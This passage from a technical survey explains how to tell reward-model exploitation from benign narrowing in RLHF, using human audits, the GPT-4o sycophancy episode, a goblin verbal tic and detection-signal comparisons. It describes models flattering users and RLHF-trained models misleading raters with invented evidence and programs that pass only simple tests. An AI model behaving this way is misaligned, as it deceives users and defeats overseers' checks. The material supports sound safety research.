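The paper also describes a run in which the reward model had learned to score apologies highly. The policy apologised more and more until training collapsed. To illustrate overoptimization, Huang and colleagues show the similarities among the hidden states of eight overoptimized responses and eight normal ones. Sixteen examples are too few to estimate how often such a comparison would mislead. Responses that repeat one pattern should resemble one another in any reasonable representation, and so should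 ten good answers in a fixed house style. Similarity within the policy's outputs therefore measures diversity and has the same weakness as embedding spread. InfoRM's distances avoid this weakness by comparing the outputs with those of the SFT model.

Huang and colleagues use the hidden states to update the reward model during training. At each step, the method treats the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to a prompt as preferred and rejected, and adjusts the reward model accordingly. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preference data rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with one policy and 78.6% with another. Policies trained this way moved further from their starting point than those trained with a fixed reward model, and they were also judged better, winning more comparisons on a public benchmark.

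However, the updates use no new human labels. If both the original scores and the hidden states favour apologies, the highest-scoring apology becomes a training example of a good answer. The gain in accuracy shows that such errors did not outweigh the improvements on ordinary comparisons, but someone would have to read the answers the policy produces most often to find out whether the errors occurred there.

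## Human audits of the outputs a policy has settled on

Once training has narrowed a policy, most of its outputs fall into a fairly small number of modes, so people can read examples from nearly every dominant mode. In a human audit, raters compare answers from each mode with the reference policy's answers to the same prompts. If answers from a mode that has become common usually win, the narrowing looks benign, but if they usually lose, the reward model has probably overrated them. The audit depends on raters being able to tell which answer is better, and sometimes they can't.

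### The steps of an audit

1. Draw prompts at random from the kinds the model will receive in use, and add some on which variety has fallen sharply. Sample answers to each prompt from both the trained policy and the reference policy.
2. Group the trained policy's answers into modes. Clustering software can suggest groups, but someone has to read them and write descriptions that a second reader could apply, such as "opens by praising the user". Count how often each mode occurs under both policies.
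3. Pair each answer in a mode with a reference-policy answer to the same prompt. Otherwise a mode that occurs mainly on hard prompts will look worse than it is.
4. Show raters the pairs in random order, without revealing which policy wrote which answer, and ask which is better by stated criteria.
5. Have the raters write down their reasons.

The pairs in step 3 compare whole answers, which may differ in more than the mode. If answers full of lists (the format Eisenstein and colleagues found) lose their comparisons, the cause could be the lists or the extra length. A developer can separate the two by editing an answer to remove one feature while keeping the rest unchanged.

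Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained language models at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts and used small edits to test their reward models. Raters improved existing summaries with minimal changes. The larger reward model preferred the improved version 83% of the time, close to the 84% for a separate group of people. When the improvement made the summary shorter, though, the reward model preferred it only 63% of the time, against 76% for people. The reward model was biased towards longer summaries, and this was barely visible in the overall figure.

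Raters' written explanations are most useful when a result is surprising. Stiennon and colleagues' raters preferred the first three sentences of news articles to the reference summaries that came with them. The researchers examined 143 of these judgements and read the explanations for the 20 strongest preferences. In 13 of the 20, the reference summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information missing from the article. The raters had judged sensibly, and the reference summaries were poor. Without the explanations, the researchers might have attributed the result to careless rating.

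### What an average win rate hides

The table gives invented results for a policy with four dominant modes. A win rate of 50% would mean that raters had no preference between the two policies.

| Dominant mode | Share under the reference policy | Share under the trained policy | Win rate against matched reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prose | 80% | 55% | 58% |
| Bulleted list | 12% | 30% | 60% |
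| Opens by praising the user | 5% | 10% | 30% |
| Refuses and recommends a professional | 3% | 5% | 15% |

The trained policy wins 54% of comparisons overall, so training helped on average. But it also doubled the share of answers that open with praise, and raters dislike those answers. A developer who saw only the average would miss this. Lists also became more common, but that loss of variety looks harmless.

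A random sample of 200 comparisons would include only about ten refusals, so it is better to collect more answers from the rare modes and weight each mode by its true share when calculating the overall win rate.

Raters cannot detect some faults from a single pair of answers. A pleasant stock phrase may become tiresome by the twentieth time, but a rater who sees it once has no reason to object. Raters should therefore also see several answers from each policy side by side. Answers to different prompts reveal a template, and repeated answers to one prompt show whether the policy has stopped giving good alternatives. Paired comparisons alone cannot detect lost alternatives, for the same reason that expected reward cannot.

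### How many answers to read

The chance that n independent answers include at least one from a mode with share s is

1 − (1 − s)^n

An auditor who reads 59 answers has a 95% chance of seeing a mode that makes up 5% of outputs. For a 1% mode, the auditor needs to read 299 answers to have the same chance. One example may not look like a pattern, however, and the auditor needs to read 124 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing the 5% mode at least three times.

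These figures apply when each answer comes from a different prompt. Suppose a mode appears in every answer to 5% of prompts and in no other answers. A sample of 60 answers, four to each of 15 prompts, has only a 54% chance of including it.

Deciding whether a mode is worse takes more work. The usual approximation for the number of comparisons needed is

n = [(1.96 · √(0.5 · 0.5) + 0.84 · √(w(1 − w))) / (0.5 − w)]²

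where w is the mode's true win rate. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

| True win rate | Paired comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 45% | 783 |
| 40% | 194 |
| 30% | 47 |
| 20% | 20 |

Confirming that a mode is overrated takes more comparisons when the overrating is slight, and rater errors raise the number further. In Stiennon and colleagues' training data, raters agreed with the researchers about 73% of the time. If raters pick the worse answer a quarter of the time for reasons unrelated to the mode, a true win rate of 40% shows up as 45%, and the number of comparisons needed rises from 194 to 783. Taking the majority of three raters' choices raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Discussion helped more. Researchers agreed with one another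 about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, though discussion can also spread one person's mistake.

Testing many modes raises the chance of a false alarm. If ten harmless modes are each tested at the 5% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear worse. Lowering the threshold to 0.5% per mode keeps the overall chance below 5%, but requires about 330 comparisons per mode instead of 194. The developer should also test on fresh answers, because a mode chosen for looking bad in one sample may have looked bad by chance.

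### Human preference as optimisation increases

Stiennon and colleagues also measured human preference directly at increasing levels of optimisation, two years before Gao and colleagues' experiment. They used no synthetic gold model, so their result doesn't depend on a large reward model being a good substitute for people.

They trained policies by PPO against an early 1.3-billion-parameter version of their reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths. Raters then compared each policy's summaries with those the Reddit posters had written of their own posts. Light optimisation made raters like the policy's summaries more. With further optimisation, raters' preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions and eventually became anti-correlated with them.

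Three policies trained against that reward model with penalty weights of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 ended at KL divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats, respectively, from the supervised model. The most heavily optimised policy with published summaries was 250 nats away and had settled on one template. Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge, a flatmate's rent and a wish to take up gymnastics all said that somebody "stubbornly" did something, that this was "negatively effecting" some part of life, and that the writer wanted help, usually with the same swearing and misspellings. The summaries still conveyed roughly what each post was about.

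Anyone who read three of the outputs would have noticed the template. It is a good example of a dominant mode but an easy test of an audit. The policies Stiennon and colleagues finally recommended were only 14 and 18 nats from their starting points, and faults nearer the peak of the curve are likely to be less obvious.

The same pool of raters supplied the training labels and judged the results, so the curve can show where the reward model departed from the raters' preferences but not where those preferences were mistaken. For example, the raters may have favored length too much. The final policies wrote longer summaries than the Reddit users did, and adjusting for length lowered their win rates by about 5 points, although the larger policy still won about 65% of comparisons. The problem was worse in an earlier OpenAI project, where raters approved of summaries that the researchers considered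 fairly poor.

Stiennon and colleagues responded by training and monitoring their raters closely. Before seeing a post, raters wrote down what they thought each summary meant, which exposed ambiguities that are hard to notice after reading the post. Most batches also included comparisons between the supervised model's summaries and those written by Reddit users. These two sources never changed, so a change in how often raters preferred one of them would have revealed drifting standards, but the rate stayed roughly constant. An audit repeated at several checkpoints needs a similar control, or a change in the raters may look like a change in the policy.

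### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers rarely publish audits of their commercial models, but OpenAI has described two cases in which a model settled on an unwanted habit. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o markedly more sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

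The update had passed through several kinds of review.

| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations on fixed datasets | Generally good, including those of behaviour, but none used for release decisions tracked sycophancy |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy |

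OpenAI released the update because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the experts' checks.

The A/B test was a poor held-out evaluator because it measured, among other things, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also introduced as a reward. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery, both the reward and the test favor it, and a larger test would only have increased confidence in the wrong conclusion. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI promised more ways for users to test models before release. That will help only if OpenAI collects something other than approval. In a passage of the statement quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025),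 OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

The expert testers felt a vague unease, which is easy to overrule. With an audit by modes, they could have counted how often the old and new models endorsed doubtful plans that users described, and compared the answers against a written standard. OpenAI had such a standard, the Model Spec, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. Asking raters instead which answer they liked better might well have reproduced the A/B test result.

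OpenAI says that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to weaken the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, a lecture for Lambert's textbook, is less cautious and says the user-feedback signal overpowered the main rewards. OpenAI published no results from training without the user-feedback reward, so the cause remains uncertain. It also gave no measure of variety, so the case shows that several checks missed exploitation, but not whether the policy's outputs had become less varied.

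OpenAI has since added sycophancy evaluations to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even on qualitative evidence and even when A/B tests look good.

### A verbal tic traced to a reward

In the second case, the habit was much smaller and the diagnosis much better. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI checked these words only because users had complained of an overfamiliar tone and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for the words to be included.

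When mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, OpenAI looked at where they appeared. The "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT offered at the time accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin". On average, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses.

The investigators next compared reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets they examined. This is a matched comparison like the one in step 3, except that both answers came from the model in training, and it tested which answers the reward scored higher rather than which ones people preferred.

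OpenAI applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but mentions of creatures also rose without that prompt, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI attributes the spread partly to reusing the model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which would teach the tic to later models. In GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins and suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

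This links a habit to a reward more convincingly than the GPT-4o account does, but it doesn't show that the reward was wrong for each answer. Outputs with goblins may have been more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to favor playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with a neutral word and scoring the answer again would test whether the word itself raised the score. OpenAI also reports no blind comparison of answers with and without creatures, and it concedes that a single "little goblin" could be charming. The harm came from repetition, which paired ratings don't detect.

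A human audit of ordinary size would probably not have found the goblins either. If a tic appears in one answer in 1,000, an auditor would have to read about 3,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For single words, it makes more sense to have software compare word counts across many outputs from the old and new models, and have people judge the words whose use has risen most.

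### Raters can be exploited too

The most serious objection to human audits is that a policy trained for human approval may learn to mislead its auditors. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens under ordinary training, with no attempt to make the model deceptive.

The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems. They trained both models with PPO. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of arguments for this task and the other on preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, the reward was whether a program passed its two simplest tests,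 because people in a pilot study mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program. They did not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF, and they earned more for correct judgements. Each condition covered 250 questions. After RLHF, the models' outputs were correct only slightly more often, but raters approved of them more.

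| Reward used in training | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific judgements | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

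The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. With the task-specific reward, raters ended up less accurate than chance. A developer relying on these raters would have seen proxy reward and human approval rise together and concluded that the model had improved, although correctness, the gold reward here, had hardly changed.

Wen and colleagues found that error rates rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of individual raters in the three conditions, so a few easily misled raters did not produce the result. Reduced effort does not explain it either. On the later outputs, raters used the full three minutes for the questions, and they spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

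After RLHF, the outputs had changed in ways that defeated the raters' usual checks. An argument for a wrong answer might previously contradict itself or cite irrelevant evidence, but now the arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more persuasive. Wrong programs had been likely to fail the first test a rater wrote, but now they often passed every one. They were also harder to read, with more complicated control flow and fewer helper functions. One program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program had passed 58.3% of the full set, yet it looked worse to the rater.

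### How far the result extends

The experiment made exploitation fairly easy. Raters wrote simple tests and the programming reward also consisted of simple tests, so training pushed the model towards programs that pass simple tests and did not reward passing any others. Wen and colleagues defend this reward by showing that it correlated with raters' judgements at 0.59, nearly as well as raters did with one another (0.63). It is a fair imitation of a reward model that has accurately learned raters' habits, but the programming condition did not use a learned reward model.

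For the question-answering task, Wen and colleagues list the question, the options and the argument as inputs to the task-specific reward model, but not the passage. A reward model without the passage cannot check a quotation and can score only how convincing the argument sounds. They do not list the passage as an input to the policy either, and if the policy never saw it, invented evidence would be much less surprising. A policy and reward model given the full passage might behave better.

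A control experiment by Wen and colleagues addresses part of this criticism. They trained the same models with correctness itself as the reward and had people judge the results on 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and raters' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than it had under the imperfect rewards. So optimisation alone does not make a model misleading to this degree, and the effect also depends on what the reward favours.

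The result weakens a favourable audit more than an unfavourable one. A consistent preference for the reference policy's answers, as at the far end of Stiennon and colleagues' curve, is good evidence that something went wrong, because RLHF gives a policy no incentive to make good answers look bad. If raters prefer the trained policy's answers, those answers may be better or only more persuasive, and the risk of confusing the two is greatest where errors are hard to see.

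### Making raters harder to fool

More time may help raters, but it is not enough without evidence. Raters had three minutes, and the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people roughly a quarter of an hour to read. They could look up a quotation but could not read the whole text. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had produced the correct answers, so people can answer these questions reliably under better conditions. The people whose judgements trained the task-specific reward model also had no time limit, yet training on that reward still caused the largest rise in raters' errors. Wen and colleagues did not test whether longer sessions would have helped their own raters.

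The reasons raters record in an audit can show which parts of an output need extra checking. One rater accepted a wrong answer because its argument cited statistics, but the model had made them up. A second person given the passage and the rater's reason would have needed to check only those statistics.

A developer can measure how easily a policy fools its raters by including prompts with checkable answers in the audit. The developer collects wrong answers from the reference and trained policies and compares how often raters accept each. About 67 wrong answers from each policy are enough to detect, with 80% power, a rise as large as the one from 41% to 65%. If the trained policy's wrong answers are more convincing, its wins on other prompts deserve less trust. If they are not, that is weaker evidence that the other wins are sound, since a policy that doesn't mislead raters on checkable prompts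 may still do so elsewhere. The developer has no reason to rely on raters' approval for the checkable prompts themselves, since the full set of tests, about 34 per problem on average, would have exposed the faulty programs immediately.

Expert raters should also help, but there is little evidence for this. OpenAI's testers sensed a problem that ordinary users had not reported, though they did not identify it. Wen and colleagues had already removed the weakest candidate raters, keeping 35 of 45 for question answering and 10 of 20 for programming, and the trained models' outputs still misled the raters they kept. Their study did not compare raters of different skill.

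Other language models can help raters by criticising an answer, suggesting tests or arguing the opposite case. Wen and colleagues note that researchers had tested few of these methods on errors that mislead people. An assisting model may also miss the same errors that the policy misses, as a language-model judge can.

Examining the model's internal activations did not solve the problem either. Wen and colleagues adapted a probe, a small classifier that reads those activations, from earlier work on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger. The original probe scored 99.3% at detecting that behaviour, where guessing would score 50%. On the programs from ordinary RLHF, the best version they found did little better than guessing.

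## How the signals compare on published runs

A useful diagnostic must change when a policy exploits its reward model, but not when a policy loses the same amount of variety by converging on better answers. Most published tests examine only the first requirement. Suppose exploitative and benign runs are equally common, and a signal rises in 90% of the exploitative ones. If it also rises in 80% of benign runs, a run in which it rises has only a 53% chance of being exploitative. If it rises in 10% of benign runs, that chance is 90%.

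### The missing control

To measure false alarms, an experimenter needs a policy that loses variety without exploiting anything. The cleanest way to get one is to train it on the gold reward. The experimenter trains two policies from the same reference policy on the same prompts, one with the proxy reward and one with the gold reward, and saves frequent checkpoints. The experimenter then pairs checkpoints from the two runs that have equal entropy or equal KL divergence and measures every signal on both, since a signal that rises equally in both is not evidence of exploitation.

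Gao and colleagues' synthetic design would make this fairly easy, because its gold reward is a model that can score any answer. But no published experiment appears to have compared the signals on policies matched in this way.

The closest comparison comes from Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025). In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, they trained language models with policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO and GRPO, using the ground-truth reward in some runs and proxy reward models in others. They studied how quickly a policy learns from each reward, not whether a warning signal can tell the runs apart.

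Their results do show why the two policies should have equal entropy or KL divergence rather than equal training time. Reward variance measures how far apart a reward model's scores are for the answers a policy is likely to give. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this lower limit on training time is ten times longer. Training on a perfectly accurate reward can therefore be very slow, and in some of their experiments training on a proxy worked better than training on the ground truth. When policies are compared after equal numbers of steps, one trained on gold reward might look healthy on every signal only because it had hardly changed.

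*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tracked the entropy of responses during RLHF with several kinds of reward, some backed by a ground-truth answer or an automatic verifier and some not. Entropy fell throughout training. On the tasks with ground truth or a verifier, the paper's own training method left less variety than its baseline did, so a large loss of variety can occur even where the reward is comparatively hard to fool. However, the tasks differed along with the rewards, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of reward errors.

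Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a setting in which the control would be easy to run. A language model makes decisions under a set of access rules and cites its reasons. For each of the 124,416 possible situations, a program can list every minimal set of facts sufficient for the decision, so it can score the cited reasons exactly. The researchers made seven weaker versions of this verifier, including one that checks only the final decision, one that uses out-of-date rules and one that substitutes a language-model judge. They trained policies against these versions while scoring every output with the exact verifier.

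Arunkumar and colleagues report that they could predict, before training began, what kind of failure a run would produce. They used an audit of the weakened verifier and a short pilot run that measured how often the reward reached its maximum. Training a policy against the exact verifier, and stopping at the same entropy as a policy trained against a weakened one, would show which warning signs also appear without exploitation.

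### Several signals on the same runs

*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) recorded most of the signals together, using models about the size of GPT-2. The runs included PPO, DPO and a version of PPO that penalises uncertain rewards. For each answer, the study recorded proxy reward, scores from two language-model judges, approximate KL divergence, length, diversity and repetition. It also measured the reward model's uncertainty by scoring each answer several times with different parts of the network randomly switched off (dropout).

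Abahana compared answers to the same 64 prompts across 30 pairs of checkpoints and classified each of the 1,920 resulting transitions by the direction the scores moved.

| Proxy reward | Main judge's score | Class | Transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Down | Reward hacking | 127 |
| Up | Up | Stable alignment | 100 |
| Down | Down | Optimisation collapse | 99 |
| Down | Up | Proxy under-alignment | 122 |
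| About the same | About the same | Conservative stagnation | 748 |
| Other combinations | Other combinations | Mixed or ambiguous | 724 |

In one transition labelled as reward hacking, the model's answer to a prompt about tax software changed from naming H&R Block and TurboTax to recommending the implausible "UberTax" and "LyftTax". The proxy reward rose, but one judge's score fell from 6 to 2 and the other's from 7 to 4.

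Reward hacking was most common under aggressive PPO, which had no KL penalty, at 37 of 256 transitions (14.45%). Penalising uncertainty reduced the count to 29 or 28, depending on the size of the penalty. Abahana acknowledges that the confidence intervals for these reductions include zero.

In 3 of the 12 training settings, reward hacking showed up on individual prompts but not in the checkpoint averages. Between steps 600 and 1,000 of aggressive PPO, the average proxy reward fell and the average judge score rose, but on 12 of the 64 prompts the proxy reward rose and the judge score fell. A developer who plotted only the averages would have thought the reward model was too strict.

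Judge noise could account for much of the reward-hacking class. The proxy and judge scores both changed in 448 transitions, which divided almost evenly among the first four classes. The study classed 127 of these as reward hacking, but about 115 would be expected if the two scores had moved independently, with the same totals of rises and falls. In 15 of the 127, the second judge's score moved in the opposite direction from the first's. Ignoring changes smaller than 0.2 points reduced the count to 86.

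The higher rate under aggressive PPO is better evidence of exploitation, but a policy with no KL penalty may also change its answers more, which would add transitions to all four classes. Each judge scored each answer only once, and no humans rated the answers. Abahana suggests repeated judging and a small set of human ratings as next steps.

### Predicting reward hacking from earlier measurements

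Abahana also tried to predict reward hacking from measurements taken before each transition. A logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.821, where guessing would give 0.5, but only about one in six of the transitions it flagged was a case of reward hacking (precision 0.167).

The coefficients show how the regression weighted each measurement. The last column gives the factor by which the predicted odds change when a measurement rises by one standard deviation and the others stay fixed.

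| Measurement before the transition | Coefficient | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Main judge's score | +0.959 | × 2.61 |
| Response length | +0.484 | × 1.62 |
| Variety of single words (distinct-1) | +0.447 | × 1.56 |
| Proxy reward | −0.432 | × 0.65 |
| Repetition of three-word sequences | −0.339 | × 0.71 |
| Variety of word pairs (distinct-2) | −0.285 | × 0.75 |
| KL divergence | −0.276 | × 0.76 |
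| Disagreement between judges | −0.210 | × 0.81 |
| Reward-model uncertainty | −0.163 | × 0.85 |
| Second judge's score | −0.158 | × 0.85 |

Higher KL divergence, more repetition and greater uncertainty all predicted less reward hacking at the next step, the opposite of what a developer might expect. Of the two diversity measures, one predicted more reward hacking and the other predicted less. Abahana warns against interpreting these relationships causally, because the measurements are correlated with one another.

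Regression to the mean is a simpler explanation for the large coefficients for the judge's score and the proxy reward. A transition counts as reward hacking when the judge's score falls and the proxy reward rises. An unusually high judge score will probably be lower next time, and an unusually low proxy reward will probably be higher, even if the policy has not changed.

The effect can be very large. Suppose both scores are pure noise, drawn afresh and independently at every checkpoint. If the earlier judge score is higher than a fraction u of possible scores, the next one will be lower with probability u. If the earlier proxy reward is higher than a fraction v, the next one will be higher with probability 1 − v. The chance of "reward hacking" is then u(1 − v), and ranking transitions by that chance gives an AUC of

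(16/3) · (5/27 − 1/32) = 0.821

This equals the study's figure to three decimal places, but the exact match is a coincidence because the study's scores were not pure noise and many of them barely changed. The calculation still shows that a predictor can reach this AUC without any information about exploitation. A fairer test would measure how much KL divergence, uncertainty and diversity improve the predictions of a model that already uses the earlier scores.

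The test data were also not fully separate from the training data. Abahana split the transitions without grouping them by prompt or run, so a model could learn that certain prompts tend to produce reward hacking and then be tested on the same prompts. Abahana notes that the AUC does not measure how well the predictor would work on new prompts or runs.

Even without these problems, the regression would not show how to tell reward hacking from benign narrowing, because it compares reward hacking with all other transitions, 82% of which were stagnant or ambiguous. It would be more useful to compare the 127 cases of reward hacking with the 100 transitions in which proxy reward and judge score both rose, preferably after matching the two groups on how much variety they lost.

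### Two failures in a practitioner's catalogue

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes different signatures for entropy collapse and reward hacking. The book covers failures from training runs on one or a few GPUs. Most of the rewards in these runs came from programs that check answers rather than from learned reward models.

| What to watch | Entropy collapse | Reward hacking through repetition |
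|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Falls from about 0.4 to below 0.05 | Not part of the signature |
| Reward | Spread within each group of answers falls to zero | Level or rising |
| KL divergence | Spikes | Rises |
| Outputs | Become identical | Turn into nonsense or loops |
| Separate language-model judge | Not part of the signature | Score falls |
| Typical timing | Steps 20–50 | Steps 50–150 |

KL divergence rises in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them. The second signature depends on a separate judge or on someone reading the outputs. The first signature would also fit a policy that gives the same correct solution every time. Verma treats entropy collapse as a failure because the policy stops exploring, which hinders further training even if the current answers are good.

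The catalogue includes a fault that can be mistaken for reward-model exploitation. If the evaluation formats prompts differently from training, a run's held-out evaluation score can fall while its training reward rises. Verma identifies this fault by a high rate of formatting errors during evaluation and none during training. A developer should rule it out before attributing the divergence to the reward.

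These signatures are a practitioner's rules of thumb, drawn from failed runs. Verma does not report how often each appears in successful runs, and describes the suggested alarm levels, such as an entropy floor of 0.10, as starting points to adjust for each project.

### Stress tests

Another approach is to make controlled changes to an answer and see how they affect its score. Afrin and Shihab describe a 2026 paper by Akter and colleagues that uses these evaluator stress tests to distinguish score gains due to better content from gains due to features a policy can exploit.

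Suppose the reference policy's answer scores 1 and the trained policy's scores 3. An editor removes the trained answer's headings and opening compliment but keeps all its advice, and the score drops to 1.4. Form therefore accounted for 1.6 of the 2 points gained. The editor can also keep the form and replace the advice with something wrong. The score should then fall sharply, and a small drop would suggest that the score depends little on the advice.

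Stress tests address the central question more directly than entropy or disagreement because they test what earned the reward. But someone has to guess which features the policy exploits and edit them without changing anything else. A test that changes only formatting would miss an invented statistic, for example, because the statistic is part of the answer's content. Sensitivity to formatting is also not always an error, because if headings help readers, a reward model should score an answer with headings above one without them.

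*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) reports 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall for a set of six anomaly detectors, which do not use stress tests. Experts labelled 2,156 episodes from Atari games, simulated robots and other small environments, and the researchers used the same episodes to choose the detection thresholds. An earlier version of the paper gives reason to treat the published accuracy figures with some care.

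At least two of the six detectors compare the proxy reward with the true objective, which developers of RLHF models cannot observe during training. Another flags unusual sequences of actions, so it could also flag a good new strategy. The two percentages are therefore not evidence that rewriting a language model's answers would detect exploitation equally well.

### Tests that counted misses or false alarms

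Some narrower studies show where individual signals go wrong. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of coding problems, compared methods for detecting reward hacking. One method used tests hidden from the model and treated a program as suspicious if it passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. The researchers reviewed every flagged solution by hand to count false alarms.

Some of the flagged programs were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case, and each of these had failed only one hidden test. Some other programs passed all the hidden tests without solving the problem. The researchers assumed that programs no method had flagged were honest, so their count of reward hacking is a minimum.

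*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tested a form of the likelihood signal. It classified an answer as supported if the policy that generated the reward model's training responses could plausibly have produced every token in it. In three PPO runs, a proxy reward model agreed with a gold model on 76%, 72% and 75% of pairs of supported answers, about as often as on its ordinary test set. The paper found that overoptimization was related to the share of unsupported answers.

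This is good evidence that unsupported answers deserve attention, but the proxy still ranked about a quarter of supported pairs wrongly, so a policy could exploit many supported answers too. Measuring false alarms would also require knowing how many unsupported answers were better than the supported ones.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* proposes the "self-internalization gap", a signal that is computed from the policy's own log-probabilities and needs no evaluator once training has started. The gap tracked quality as measured by a stronger reference verifier, and it could detect when a policy trained with a weak verifier had stopped improving.

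But in the same study, the result depended on which evaluation was treated as the ground truth. Verifiers that followed the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without the rubric preferred the base model. The trained policy's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

### The signals side by side

The table lists the most informative published test of each signal for telling exploitation from benign narrowing.

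| Signal | What it measures | Best published test | What counted as truth | Exploitation it misses | Benign change it flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy and diversity | Spread of the policy's answers | Abahana | Two language-model judges | Overrated answers that leave variety unchanged | Settling on better answers |
| Gold reward falling as proxy reward rises | Direction of quality | Gao and colleagues | A large reward model | Errors in the gold reward itself | None, if the gold reward is right |
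| Held-out evaluator | Quality according to a scorer outside training | *EvilGenie* | Human review of flagged programs | Errors the evaluator shares with the proxy | Honest programs that fail one hidden test |
| Ensemble disagreement | Spread of several reward models' scores | Gleave and Irving | An "oracle" reward model | Errors all the models share | Good answers unlike the training data |
| Likelihood | Whether the data-generating policy could plausibly have written the answer | *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* | A gold reward model | Familiar padding and flattery | New and better solutions |
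| Distance in a reward model's representation | How unusual an answer's features are | Miao and colleagues | GPT-4's labels | Overrated answers close to the SFT model's | Unusually good answers |
| Score changes after edits | Whether form or content earned the reward | Stiennon and colleagues' edited summaries | Human raters | Faults the edits do not touch | Formatting that really helps readers |
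| Human audit | Which answers people judge better | Wen and colleagues | Known correct answers | Errors that persuade raters | Good answers that raters cannot follow |

In five of the eight rows, the reference answers came from another model, so those tests may count some shared errors as correct. Stiennon and colleagues had human raters judge edited summaries, but they used the edits to test a reward model on existing summaries rather than on outputs from a policy exploiting it. Wen and colleagues ran the strongest test in the table, with exact answers and outputs from real RLHF runs, but they tested human judgement, which often failed.

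Gleave and Irving also used existing summaries. Coste and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues studied disagreement during optimisation, but without a matched benign run.

### Two invented runs with equal entropy loss

This example is invented, with numbers chosen so that some of the easier-to-measure signals are misleading. Two developers start from the same reference policy and train it with different reward models. They test the trained models on messages that describe a plan for a home repair, and most of the plans contain a mistake. They sort the answers into five kinds.

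| Kind of answer | Reference policy | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 30% | 5% | 5% |
| Praises the plan, then gives advice | 30% | 5% | 80% |
| List of steps | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Recommends a professional | 15% | 5% | 5% |
| Points out the mistake, then gives advice | 5% | 80% | 5% |

The developers apply the checks roughly in order of cost, with human judgement last.

| Check | Run A | Run B |
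|---|---|---|
| 1. Entropy over kinds of answer | 1.48 to 0.78 nats | 1.48 to 0.78 nats |
| 2. KL divergence over kinds of answer | 1.91 nats | 0.57 nats |
| 3. Rise in proxy reward | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4. Rise in a held-out judge's score, on the same scale | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 5. Disagreement in an unused ensemble | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.5 to 0.5 |
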